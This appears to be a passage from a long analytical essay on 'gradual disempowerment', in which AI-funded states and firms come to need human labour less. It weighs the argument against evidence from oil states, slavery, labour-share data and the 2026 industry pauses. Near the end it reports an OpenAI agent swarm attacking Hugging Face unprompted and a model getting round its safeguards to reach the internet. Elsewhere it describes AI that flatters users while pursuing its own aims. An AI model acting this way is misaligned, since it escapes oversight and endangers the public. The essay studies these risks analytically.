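Rulers need money, soldiers and officials, and until now they have had to get them from people. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," Duvenaud told Wiblin. He thinks this is why Western states have treated their people well for the last two or three centuries. In his account, democracy spread because countries that educated their citizens and gave them power built stronger armies and economies. Governments also had to let people move freely so they could get to work.

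Taxes on AI profits could replace taxes on wages. Armed drones and surveillance software could replace soldiers and police, and other AI systems could replace the officials who write and enforce rules. Rulers would then no longer have to worry that these people might refuse orders, as soldiers might if told to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives.

Duvenaud expects politicians who take advice from AI to represent voters better at first, although they may gradually become mouthpieces for it. He expects parties to promise to protect jobs but have no workable way to slow automation, because any country that slowed it would fall behind. If 30% or 40% of people then have no work and plenty of time to protest, he thinks a state that tolerated protest as fully as democracies do now would collapse, so governments would restrict it.

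Wiblin pointed out a tension in this, since people would lose their political power because they had become so good at using it. Duvenaud agreed that this was what he meant. But protesters who can bring down a state still have a lot of leverage over it. A government could safely ignore them only after automating its police as well as its economy. The order therefore matters, because if a country automated its offices 20 years before its police, its citizens would have those 20 years to bargain.

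### A richer state that needs its workers less

A hypothetical example, which is not from the paper, shows how a state can gain from automation while its workers lose influence over it. Before automation, an economy produces 100, of which 60 goes to wages. A 30% tax on all income raises 30, including 18 from wages. Automation then triples output to 300 but halves wages to 30. The tax now raises 90, including 9 from wages.

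| | Before automation | After automation | After automation, if the state pays workers 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 300 | 300 |
| Wages | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Tax revenue | 30 | 90 | 90 |
| Share of tax that comes from wages | 60% | 10% | 10% |
| Workers' income after tax and payments | 42 | 21 | 61 |
| Workers' income as a share of output | 42% | 7% | about 20% |

If every worker had gone on strike before automation, the state would have lost at least 18 of its 30. After automation, it would lose 9 of its 90, as long as the machines kept running.

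Relative disempowerment is a fall in people's share of resources and influence. Absolute disempowerment is a fall in what they can obtain, which in the worst case leaves them without enough food or shelter. Without help, the workers in the table suffer both. The state could reverse the absolute loss by paying them 40. They would then be better off than before, and the state would have 50 left for everything else, compared with 30 at the start. But the workers' share of output would still be less than half what it was, and about two-thirds of their income would depend on the government's willingness to keep paying.

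Relative disempowerment can happen without wages falling. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) explains how labour's share of income can shrink while wages rise. If wages in the example rose from 60 to 75 instead of falling, workers would be better off and might not notice that they were losing anything, but their share of output before tax would still drop from 60% to 25%.

The flat tax makes the state's finances look healthier than they might be. As *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) explains, most European countries tax labour more heavily than capital, so a falling labour share increases the deficit. With a tax of 40% on wages and 20% on other income, revenue in the example would rise from 32 to 66 but fall from 32% of output to 22%. If spending on hospitals and schools grew with the economy, the government would run short of money even though it had twice as much as before.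 It would then have a reason to tax capital more, which would make it depend even less on its workers.

Duvenaud thinks relative disempowerment could become absolute. He expects most goods and services to get cheaper at first, and people may live in luxury for a long time while the machine economy grows around them. Eventually something basic, such as land or energy, becomes scarce. A family whose income had doubled would still be in trouble if machines had bid up the price of food and electricity tenfold. Duvenaud also imagines a family living comfortably on an acre of land, which the rest of society comes to see as a selfish waste because the land and its energy could support millions of digital minds.

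### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues also apply their argument to culture, the ideas, customs and stories that people pass on. Until now, ideas have depended on living people to remember and repeat them, which limits how much they can harm those people. The Shakers, a Christian sect that forbids sex, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and have only a handful now, and a creed that killed its believers would disappear faster.

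AI could replace people both as the makers of culture and as its audience. Language models already write articles and songs, and some people turn to them for company. AI systems could also write for one another. If shoppers left their buying to AI agents, sellers could use software to find the phrases that make those agents choose a product. A way of describing shoes could then spread to every online shop without any person liking, repeating or even reading it. Duvenaud worries that a culture that spreads between machines could drift in ways that are bad for people.

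The argument about culture is weaker than those about the economy and the state, because culture's need for living people to pass it on has never protected them very well. Chinese families bound their daughters' feet for centuries, and the custom could last because it crippled girls but rarely killed them. People also keep some influence over what AI systems write, since developers train them largely on human writing and customers can stop using them. Culture matters to the overall argument mainly because it shapes what people demand from employers and governments.

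### Why repairing one system burdens another

If wages fell, people would probably ask the government for help, and judging by the example, it could afford to provide it. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this would solve the problem, because it shifts the burden from the economy to the state. Before automation, the workers in the example would keep their wages even if their party lost an election. Afterwards, with 40 of their 61 coming from the government, losing one election could cost them most of their income. They would also have less to bargain with, because 90% of the government's revenue would come from elsewhere, mainly from the owners of machines.

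Those owners could spend their money on lobbying, and on news, films and AI assistants that make opposition to automation seem backward. Any new law in their favour would bring them more money to spend in the same way. This positive feedback runs through all three systems. By the time people tried to use the state to correct the economy, economic power would already have influenced both the state and the voters who were supposed to control it.

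Duvenaud adds that people who live on government payments have more reason to fight one another. A carpenter who gets rich by building houses takes nothing from the baker next door. But if the government distributes a fixed sum, more for one group means less for another. Duvenaud compares the recipients to baby birds cheeping for food. The government would also have to decide whose way of life deserved support, which would give each group a reason to want the others silenced. He admits that the groups could instead campaign together for a larger sum. A larger sum would be easier to win in a fast-growing economy.

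A government can grow stronger without weakening its population. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) accepts that a government can gain control at the people's expense, but adds that both can lose it at the same time. It cites an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for 88% of business use of language models through programming interfaces, so a failure at one of them could affect many companies at once. A government that used the same models to pay benefits would be vulnerable in the same way, however generous it was.

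Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account includes only positive feedback. He thinks Kulveit and colleagues describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, although conflict and organised resistance have often changed how people use a technology. The objection is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance and argue that pressure from each system would weaken it in the others. Their argument gives a reason to expect weak resistance, but it doesn't show that resistance would be too weak to prevent catastrophe. Jedlička also expects the prospect of advanced AI to cause upheaval before the technology arrives. If he is right, the timing would favour workers, because their employers would still need them when they protested.

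### The production web

A fully automated shoe factory still needs people to buy its shoes. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, a post from March 2021, the AI researcher Andrew Critch described how firms might do without human customers as well as human workers. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) revised the story, in which automated firms form a "production web".

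The story starts with software that advises managers and turns out to be capable of doing most of their job. Firms that automate more can sell more cheaply, so their competitors either follow or close. Living standards rise, and most people who lose their jobs get generous severance. The automated firms begin to prefer dealing with one another, because human partners negotiate too slowly. Mines sell metal to manufacturers, manufacturers sell robots to builders, and builders put up power stations that supply the mines. Eventually these firms can get everything they need from each other.

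At that point, in Critch and Russell's words, they have no "production- or consumption-driven incentive to protect human well-being". The story ends with them using up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need but machines don't. Critch and Russell compare a self-contained economy to an algal bloom, which lives on sunlight and seawater without help from people but can still poison swimmers.

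Critch's post tells the story in three versions. In one, the software replaces managers first, in another it replaces engineers first, and in the last the banks automate themselves to keep up. All three end the same way because competition rewards whoever takes the next step in automation. Critch compares this to a group of friends walking to a restaurant, who will get there whoever is in front. Shutting down one company would therefore achieve little, because competitors would take over its work, as they did when Arthur Andersen collapsed.

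One reader of the post asked why a firm would stop benefiting its shareholders if its AI managers were trying to serve them. The reader argued that such a firm could compete as hard as any other and pass its profits to its owners, who could spend them on protecting farmland. Critch answered that directors would give up control to save time. The AI chief executive would consult them regularly at first, but because rival firms made decisions faster, the directors would tell it to consult them less, and the firm would drift away from what they wanted.

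This explains how directors might lose track of what their firm was doing, but not why they would lose their dividends. A board that is too slow to approve every contract can still ask for a share of the profits once a year. Paying it wouldn't put the firm at much of a disadvantage. A firm that could grow by 10% a year by reinvesting all its profits would still grow by 9.9% if it paid out 1% of them. After a century, a rival that paid out nothing would be only about 10% larger. For the story to end as it does, looking after people would have to cost much more than this, or owners would have to lose the power to enforce their claims.

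The firms also need money to expand, and some of it now comes from workers' savings, for instance through pension funds. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) develops a theory of when automation could finance its own growth without those savings. It treats this question separately from what machines can do and whether people still have jobs. Firms could therefore stop needing workers' savings while still needing their labour.

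A production web would be independent of people only if machines could do every essential job in it. Suppose it relies on 20 industries, and people still run one of them, the repair of large electrical transformers. A strike by the repairers could eventually stop the other 19. But there might be only a few thousand repairers, and they might demand higher pay for themselves rather than schools and hospitals for everyone. Production could therefore still depend on human labour while that dependence protects very few people.

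*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which robots replace people as customers and voters as well. The robots become legal persons, join unions and promise to give their earnings to charity. They soon produce and consume most of the world's goods, and people become a minority of the electorate, so human votes alone can no longer win elections. Legislators would first have to give robots the vote, which they could refuse to do while people were still the majority.

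People might come to depend on the automated firms for food, power and medicine. Critch and Russell mention ants that feed on acacia trees until they can no longer digest anything else, and then have to protect the trees to survive. People in that position would need the firms more than the firms needed them, and shutting the firms down could cause a famine.

The last of the paper's six claims requires the loss of influence to be permanent, and dependence alone wouldn't make it so. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people could be numerous and prosperous and still be permanently disempowered, but only if they had lost their influence with no realistic way to get it back. People in cities already depend completely on electricity companies, for example, but their governments can still regulate those companies or take them over.

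Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, is more pessimistic. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, he treats gradual disempowerment as the default outcome, even if developers learn to align each AI with its user, and thinks people are unlikely to survive it for long. Duvenaud puts the chance of losing much of what humanity values by 2100 at 70–80%, but he doesn't expect gradual disempowerment alone to cause the loss. He thinks people will most likely lose some of their influence gradually, and then either fail to align a more powerful AI or face a much faster takeover.

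## Evidence for and against the protective effect of labour

The argument for gradual disempowerment depends on the historical claim that institutions have looked after people largely because they needed their work. If that is right, people should have done worse where rulers and employers could manage without their work.

### Governments that live on oil

Oil states are the closest thing to an experiment on whether labour protects citizens. A government that sells oil can pay its soldiers and officials without taxing anyone's wages. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) treat these "rentier states" as a preview of governments funded by AI profits. They argue that citizens who pay no tax take less part in politics, and that oil money keeps the elite and the army loyal.

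Ross (2015) reviewed hundreds of studies in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* and concluded that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. By then, no country with more oil and gas income per head than Mexico had successfully become democratic since 1960.

But a third factor could explain both the oil dependence and the dictatorship. A country with a long history of bad government, for example, may have few industries apart from oil. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, therefore compared countries with their own pasts, using data going back to 1800. Of the 53 countries they studied that relied on oil or minerals, only eight tended to become less democratic as their resource income rose, while 19 tended to become more democratic and 26 showed no clear pattern.

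Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found two problems. The first was that the country-by-country comparison had no control group. Oil states became somewhat more democratic after the mid-1970s, but countries without oil moved much further in that direction, so oil may still have slowed democratization.

The second problem was the period studied. No country produced much oil before 1918, and until the 1970s a few foreign companies kept most of the profits. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced better contracts on the companies. Andersen and Ross cite an estimate that the governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without significant oil became democratic more than twice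 as often as those with it, and five times as often when Andersen and Ross counted only the larger producers as oil states.

The timing supports a protective effect of labour, because oil began to hold back democracy only once governments received the money. Andersen and Ross say they can't prove this explanation without better data on nationalisation. The effect of oil is also modest. An extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowered a country's democracy score by one to five points out of 100 over five years, depending on which year they took as the turning point. They think the true effect on dictatorships is larger, because this figure averages dictatorships with democracies.

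Researchers still disagree about how general the pattern is. Ahmadov (2013), in *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, combined 246 estimates from 29 studies and found a negative link between oil and democracy that varied by region and national institutions. Bergougui and Murshed (2020) studied 100 developing countries and found apparent evidence of a resource curse when they left out earlier institutions that favoured democracy, so older differences between countries may explain part of the apparent effect. Schmoll and Swenson, in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, still see no consensus that the curse exists, but they find substantial evidence that large oil wealth stabilises authoritarian rule. In *Ballots over Barrels*, they report that oil has not transformed Guyana's politics as the theory predicts, though Guyana began pumping oil only in 2019, which leaves little time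 to test the theory.

The evidence is weaker for democracies. According to Ross, some studies find that oil makes them more stable, while others find no such effect. Norway was a democracy long before it discovered a major oil field in 1969, and it has remained one. Oil money seems to help dictators stay in power more than it turns democracies into dictatorships, so the evidence from oil gives only limited support to the fear that AI profits would lead elected governments to abandon their voters.

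### Soldiers, workers and schools

For the longer history, Kulveit and colleagues rely on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990) that war forced European rulers to bargain with their subjects. A king who wanted an army needed their money and men. When some resisted, he offered them courts, parliaments or other rights in exchange for their cooperation. As armies grew to include much of the male population, ordinary people gained bargaining power.

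Several extensions of the vote fit this account. Britain gave the vote to nearly all men in 1918, after millions who could not vote had served in the First World War. The United States lowered the voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting 19-year-olds to fight in Vietnam.

Tilly also described rulers who took what they needed without much bargaining. Russia's tsars needed peasants as soldiers and farm workers. A law code of 1649 tied peasants to their landlords' estates, and Peter the Great later conscripted some of them for life. Serfdom lasted until 1861. Unlike Dutch merchants, who could move their money abroad if the government treated them badly, Russian peasants could not legally leave their villages.

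The history of schooling also fits poorly with the claim that people are protected because states need their labour. Kulveit and colleagues present mass education as a response to the state's dependence on its citizens, citing a 2022 article by the political scientist Agustina Paglayan. But Paglayan argues in that article that governments built schools mainly to teach obedience after outbreaks of mass violence. Chile's government, for instance, expanded primary schooling after a civil war in 1859.

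In an article the year before, Paglayan used data on 109 countries over 200 years to test whether democracy expanded primary schooling. On average, democracy had little or no effect on primary enrolment. In three-quarters of the countries, most children had access to primary school before the transition to democracy.

Her findings count against the idea that governments provided schools because they had become accountable to voters. They fit a broader version of Kulveit and colleagues' argument, in which rulers invest in people whose cooperation they need. But fear of rebellion is a different motive from the need for workers, and it could outlast that need, at least until machines could police a rebellious population.

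Kulveit and colleagues also say that investment in schooling helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies about two generations later. Singapore educated its people at least as well, yet the same party has governed it since 1959.

### Slavery and forced labour

Slavery is the hardest case for the view that being needed protects people. In 1860, nearly four million people were enslaved in the United States, and the cotton they grew made up more than half of the country's exports. Yet the South's dependence on their labour brought them no rights, and several states made it a crime to teach them to read.

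Being needed for their labour didn't always keep enslaved people alive. Traders landed more than two million Africans in Britain's Caribbean colonies, but fewer than 700,000 enslaved people were living there when Britain ended slavery in 1834. Sugar planters needed a workforce, but they could replace any particular worker as long as ships kept arriving. After Britain banned the trade in 1807, some planters took more care of pregnant women and infants because they could no longer buy replacements. Being harder to replace helped these workers, but they remained enslaved.

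A shortage of workers can make coercion more attractive. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people in the mid-fourteenth century. In England, wages rose despite laws to hold them down, and serfdom gradually disappeared. But in much of eastern Europe, landlords eventually responded to the scarcity of labour by tightening serfdom.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky explained this difference in 2011 with a model in which scarce labour has two opposite effects. It makes each worker's output more valuable, so employers gain more by forcing people to work. It also improves the jobs workers could escape to, which makes it harder to hold them by force. Where workers can flee to towns, the second effect can outweigh the first.

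Qatar shows that a government can serve one group while depending on the work of another. Foreigners make up about nine in ten residents and do nearly all the work in private companies, but this work has protected them far less than citizenship has protected Qataris. For decades, the law stopped foreign workers from changing jobs without their employer's permission. Qatari citizens, many of whom work for the government, pay no income tax and get free health care.

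Black South Africans' labour helped them win political rights. The apartheid state denied them the vote but couldn't run its mines and factories without them. After a wave of strikes in Durban in 1973, the government legalised Black trade unions in 1979, which became a major force in the campaign that ended apartheid. Sanctions and protests mattered too, but the unions could stop production, which enslaved workers in the American South had very little chance to do.

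These cases suggest that people benefit from being needed when they can leave, refuse or organise, but they don't show that it would be harmless to stop being needed. The historian Patrick Wolfe pointed out that white Americans mainly wanted labour from Black people but land from Native Americans. Slaveholders had a financial reason to keep the people they enslaved alive. Settlers had less reason to keep Native Americans nearby, and in 1838 the US government marched about 16,000 Cherokee out of their homeland. Perhaps 4,000 died. This precedent is worrying for the scenario in which machines and people compete for land. The contrast between the two groups isn't complete, though, because Spanish colonists forced many Native Americans to work.

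### The labour share

Kulveit and colleagues write that labour's share of American output has stayed "remarkably stable at around 60% for over a century". In the Penn World Table, one source they cite, the share was still just under 60% in 2019, so their number is about right for the economy as a whole. But the table alone can't show a century of stability, because it starts in 1950.

Bureau of Labor Statistics figures show a decline in the share of output that workers receive in the business sector outside farming. The share stayed above 60% for most of the second half of the twentieth century, but fell to 53.8% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since the series began in 1947.

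Part of the difference between the measures comes from what statisticians count as labour income. A self-employed plumber who makes $80,000 a year earns some of it from her work and some from owning a van and tools, but her accounts don't separate the two. In 2013 the economists Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin found that about a third of the decline in the published American labour share came from the method of estimating such people's labour income, while the rest seemed to be real.

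Most of the decline in labour's share of income happened before companies began using chatbots, so AI can't have started it. The share is also only a rough guide to how much an economy needs its people. A chief executive's salary counts as labour income, so the share could hold steady while a few highly paid people replaced thousands of clerks.

### Jobs since ChatGPT

The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked survey answers to official records of pay and hours for 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations that chatbots might affect. In 2025 they reported that chatbots had no significant effect on pay or hours, and they could rule out average changes of more than one or two per cent. Yale's Budget Lab found in October 2025 that the mix of American jobs was changing only slightly faster than it had when computers and the internet spread.

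The strongest evidence of harm concerns young people. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used American payroll records to compare workers of different ages in jobs more and less exposed to AI. In an August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, they found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. The gap was 13% in the first version, a year earlier.

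These results can all be true. A company that stops hiring junior programmers but keeps its experienced ones would hardly change average pay but would leave a 23-year-old without a first job. It would also reduce workers' bargaining power with little resistance, because people who were never hired can't go on strike.

We can't infer much from this evidence about what happens when AI can do nearly everything. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model, inspired by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise as machines take over more tasks, then collapse shortly before machines take over the last ones. Healthy wages today are therefore compatible with their forecast, but we would also expect them if the forecast were wrong, so we can't yet use employment figures to test it.

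### Ownership, law and votes

A critical post, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that wages may disappear but denies that all humans would lose economic power. If AI systems can't own property, everything they earn goes to the people who own them. If the law let them keep wages, competition would probably push those wages down. For example, if an AI worker earned $10 an hour and cost $1 an hour to run, investors would start more copies until the pay fell to about $1, leaving the AI almost nothing to save. Governments could also tax AI earnings at more than 50% and give the money to people.

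The post predicts that a small group of owners, executives and officials will become extremely powerful. It estimates that extreme concentration of power and a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI are each about ten times more likely than a world in which AI does what its users want but all humans lose power anyway. Its main reason is that the leaders of a few countries and companies could ask honest AI advisers what was going wrong and agree to stop it.

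This is a strong objection to the claim that *everyone* would lose influence, but it should reassure few people. The poorer half of American households own about 2.5% of the country's household wealth, according to the Federal Reserve.

The post also describes how the owners might lose control. Suppose many companies sell AI that flatters its users and spends some resources on aims of its own. Cautious people refuse to use it, and their wealth grows by 5% a year while enthusiasts' wealth grows by 8%. If the two groups start equally rich, the cautious group's share falls from a half to about a fifth in 50 years. The enthusiasts become richer but control less and less of what their AI does. This scenario requires AI that stays somewhat misaligned for decades. The post presents this as doubtful because people could set millions of AI systems to work on fixing the problem.

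Legal rights to income can protect people who don't work for it, though imperfectly. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016, after oil prices had fallen, Governor Bill Walker cut the payment by about half to $1,022, and the state's supreme court ruled that he could. But no government has abolished the dividend, which remains popular with voters.

The best evidence that votes matter on their own comes from Brazil, which introduced electronic voting machines in the 1990s. Many people with little schooling had been spoiling their paper ballots by mistake, and the machines made it easier to cast a valid vote. The economist Thomas Fujiwara found that the change led state governments to spend more on public health care, and that fewer mothers with little education had underweight babies. Voters with little schooling had gained political influence without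 becoming more useful as workers.

Fujiwara's result is good evidence that votes are more than a by-product of labour. But Brazil's government still depended on human workers, as do governments that look after their pensioners.

### Resistance

Jedlička thinks gradual scenarios underestimate resistance. He also expects countries to respond differently and early choices to be hard to reverse. He thinks the European Union, with its stronger tradition of protecting workers, might absorb job losses better than the United States, while China's Communist Party could control how companies use AI. Such differences would make disempowerment less likely to happen everywhere at once, though competition between states, which Kulveit and colleagues emphasise, could still push them all in the same direction.

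Jedlička adds that AI threatens many skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier victims of automation. American screenwriters struck for 148 days in 2023 and won limits on how studios could use AI. They succeeded partly because the studios still needed them to write scripts.

Jedlička's older examples are less encouraging. When the Luddites smashed textile machines in 1811 and 1812, the British government sent in troops and made machine-breaking punishable by death. He accepts that crushing a revolt can strengthen the people in charge, but he faults Kulveit and colleagues for assuming that AI-equipped police could contain one.

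The Swing Riots, in which English farm labourers attacked threshing machines from 1830, achieved more. The economists Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found that areas near the violence gave more support in 1831 to candidates who favoured electoral reform, which helped bring about the Reform Act of 1832. The Act gave the vote mostly to middle-class men, and many farm labourers did not get it until 1884. Their protest had frightened the people in power, who still needed soldiers and constables to stop it.

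## Whether the process can be stopped or steered

The Swing Riots kept threshing machines off many English farms for years, but farmers eventually brought them back. Land would expect much the same of any attempt to restrain technocapital. He never set out his reasons in order, but they come to roughly this:

1. Collective decisions take time, and as the process speeds up, people have less and less of it.
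2. When a government restrains capital in one place, capital moves to another.
3. Every restraint therefore rewards whoever evades it.
4. No authority can restrain everyone at once.
5. So nobody can stop the process.

In his 2017 introduction to accelerationism, Land complains that people treat their time for thinking as constant, although it is shrinking. He believes public institutions are now so rushed that doing anything "would take too long". He says accelerationists can only reply "You're finally saying that now?" to anyone who insists on acting.

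Governments are slow to write laws, but they can react fast to an emergency. In March 2020, Covid-19 cases were doubling every few days in many countries, and by early April governments had told about half the world's people to stay at home. They acted within weeks because the danger was obvious, but they took decades to act on lead in petrol, whose harm was less obvious. Land's point about time is therefore more convincing for a gradual loss of influence, which has no moment of crisis, than for a sudden disaster.

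"Exit" is Land's word for leaving an arrangement instead of arguing about it. In blog posts such as "Capital Escapes", he argues that exit prevents politics from controlling capital, which can always be moved or hidden. His view also implies that nobody can leave capital behind, because he equates capital with exit itself. Asked about an exit from capitalism, he answered, "Capital is nothing but pure exit", a line quoted by Platypus (2019), a Marxist publication.

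New investment can go to another country more easily than existing facilities can move. A data centre that makes $100 million a year in profit would save $20 million a year by moving from a country with a 30% profit tax to one with a 10% tax. If the move costs $150 million, recovering that would take seven and a half years, and the chips would probably be out of date by then. But the owner can build the next data centre in the lower-tax country. This kind of pressure helped bring the average corporate tax rate worldwide down from about 40% in 1980 to about 23% in the early 2020s.

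Countries have also tried to make it harder for companies to avoid tax by shifting profits abroad. In 2021 more than 130 of them agreed that large multinationals should pay at least 15% tax on their profits. Land's critics can cite that agreement, but he can cite the G7's 2025 decision to exempt American companies from the main parts of it.

### Competition and coordination

Kulveit and colleagues accept most of this argument. They expect competitors to displace anyone who resists the pressure to replace people with AI. They add that the more a rule costs a company, the more the company gains by getting round it. If only some countries give up the benefits of AI to protect their citizens, the countries where people have the least influence may end up with the strongest economies.

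*Gradual Disempowerment* also argues that waiting makes restraint harder, because people stop learning skills they expect AI to replace. A student who expects AI to take over translation won't spend four years learning Japanese, and an agency that expects the same will stop training translators. If a government later wanted people to do this work, too few would know how.

Yet *Gradual Disempowerment* concludes that intervention is still possible. It disagrees with Land about whether rivals can agree on a restraint and keep to it, which they have sometimes done and sometimes failed to do. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to phase out gases that damage the ozone layer and to stop trading in them with countries that stayed outside. A country that refused to join therefore lost customers instead of gaining them. Every country eventually joined, and together they have phased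 out about 99% of the chemicals the treaty controls. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, however, had no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for years after signing it.

AI is harder to restrain than the gases that damaged the ozone layer, because industry found affordable substitutes for those gases and has none for AI. But a large data centre is harder to hide than a germ laboratory. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of those chips. Governments can restrict supply at these two companies, although a firm that can't import chips may still rent them abroad.

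Some obstacles to coordination are laws that could be changed. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a Chinese-language article from December 2026, explains that an agreement between AI companies to slow down might count as a cartel, and that OpenAI has asked lawmakers whether it would be legal. A legislature could make such agreements legal by passing an exemption.

### The remedies in "Gradual Disempowerment"

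Kulveit and colleagues propose four kinds of remedy, starting with measurement. They want statisticians to record AI's share of national output separately from the shares of labour and capital. They also want to track how many major corporate decisions AI makes, how much it spends without supervision, and how much popular culture it produces. They suggest measuring the complexity of legislation to gauge whether people can still understand their own laws.

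Mowshowitz asks what anyone would do about a bad reading. One answer, which isn't in the paper, is to decide in advance. Some countries already raise the pension age automatically as people live longer. A parliament could now pass a similar law for a tax that begins when AI's share of output reaches, say, 20%. Voters would then make the decision while employers and governments still needed them, though a later parliament could repeal the tax.

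The next kind of remedy limits AI directly. Governments could require people to oversee critical decisions, restrict what AI can own, and tax its revenue to support human incomes. Mowshowitz replies that plenty of people would agree to be an AI's "sock puppet", signing whatever it decided. He also doubts that oversight helps when the supervisor can't follow the decision and will lose her job if she delays it. The tax would be hard to apply if AI directs nearly all work, because nobody could easily say which revenue it generated. A tax on all profits would avoid that problem. Kulveit and colleagues themselves expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps.

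Kulveit and colleagues also want to strengthen human influence, for example through faster and more representative democratic procedures and AI delegates that bargain for people at machine speed. A delegate could help a tenant negotiate with a landlord's software, but the tenant would need a way to check that the delegate was acting in their interest. They warn, though, that direct democracy could leave the state more exposed to a culture that had already drifted away from people's interests.

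The last remedy, system-wide alignment, is mainly a call for research into how a society of people and machines could keep serving people. *Gradual Disempowerment* concedes that it lacks "a compelling positive vision" of such a society, and that no one has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process. These are serious admissions, but they describe what people knew in 2025 and don't show that a plan is impossible.

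Mowshowitz thinks restraining the use of AI would be much harder than pausing its development. A handful of companies train the most advanced models, while millions of firms can use them, and each has its own reason to. In 2026 some of the companies training them tried to pause development.

### The pauses of 2026

Employees of AI companies issued a letter in July, and in August OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks. In September *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called for the whole industry to slow down. His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors and that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being told to.

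Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compared studying them for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 he believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, but he said limits on the pace of development would need agreement across the industry and, later, between governments.

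OpenAI paused training of its most powerful models that month after one of them got round its safeguards and reached the internet. OpenAI also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. President Trump rejected a general slowdown, saying the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, September 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue*). On 29 September, he and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord that calls for internal controls and an outside auditor (Associated Press, September 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

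On 30 November Anthropic announced a longer delay, putting off the main training of its next model from November until at least January to improve security and alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that the company will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on more capable ones. The same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable superintelligence should become relative to people.

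Land could say that this is what he expected. The companies acted separately and briefly, the accord binds nobody, and the president refused to slow AI development. Even Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calls stopping "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first. He estimates that the leading American companies are usually within a few months of each other and seldom lead their Chinese rivals by more than 6 to 12 months (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). A company that stopped alone for a year could therefore expect to lose its lead. The promise about evaluators has also weakened in practice. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, they haven't received an employee's full access, partly because the companies have trade secrets to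 protect.

Those who think the process can be steered can reply that people noticed a danger and gave up something to reduce it. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its September pause came at a "real competitive cost". Amodei also asked for laws that would bind his own company. His reason, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, is that a single firm that ignored the rules could endanger the public.

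Competition sometimes rewards restraint as well. Amodei asks new recruits who came because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates praise a practice just to get the job, but if rival companies adopt it anyway, competition has still led them to act with more restraint.

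Anthropic's shares didn't fall either. UA.News reports that they rose 16% on the day of the announcement, but a broker recommended them and they joined an MSCI index the same day, so the delay may have had nothing to do with the rise. Owners of capital don't all have the same interest in speed. One journalist UA.News cites thinks slowing down suits the laboratories because each new model costs more than the last, while Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to the laboratories, disagrees with the calls to slow down.

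Whether a pause recurs matters more than how long it lasts. If each model helps to build the next in 120 days, ten generations take 1,200 days. A single six-week delay adds 42 days. A 14-day wait after every model adds 140 days, and the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants the law to impose would add 600 to 900. These are upper limits, because engineers could keep working with the older models during each wait.

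Pauses of a few weeks do little to show whether Land or his opponents are right, because both would expect them. Kulveit and colleagues cite the political scientist Allan Dafoe, who argued in 2015 that competition can constrain the long-term outcome even if everyone can make uncompetitive choices for a while. The pauses were also a limited test, because they delayed new models for safety and security but did not slow the replacement of workers by models already on sale.

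### From "unstoppable" to "welcome"

Land wrote in 2017 that the point of analysing capitalism is "to do more of it". But forecasting something isn't the same as recommending it, as the case of the hand-loom weaver shows, and people can often reduce the harm from something they can't stop. Japan, for example, can't prevent earthquakes, so it requires builders to design for them.

Land needs a premise about value to get from "it cannot be stopped" to "it should be welcomed". Being unstoppable does not make something good, as incurable diseases show. If resistance is futile, people have a reason not to resist, but no reason to be pleased or to help. Land could argue that the outcome is good in itself, which would be enough, but then inevitability would add nothing and his case would depend on his arguments about human limits and the value of intelligence.

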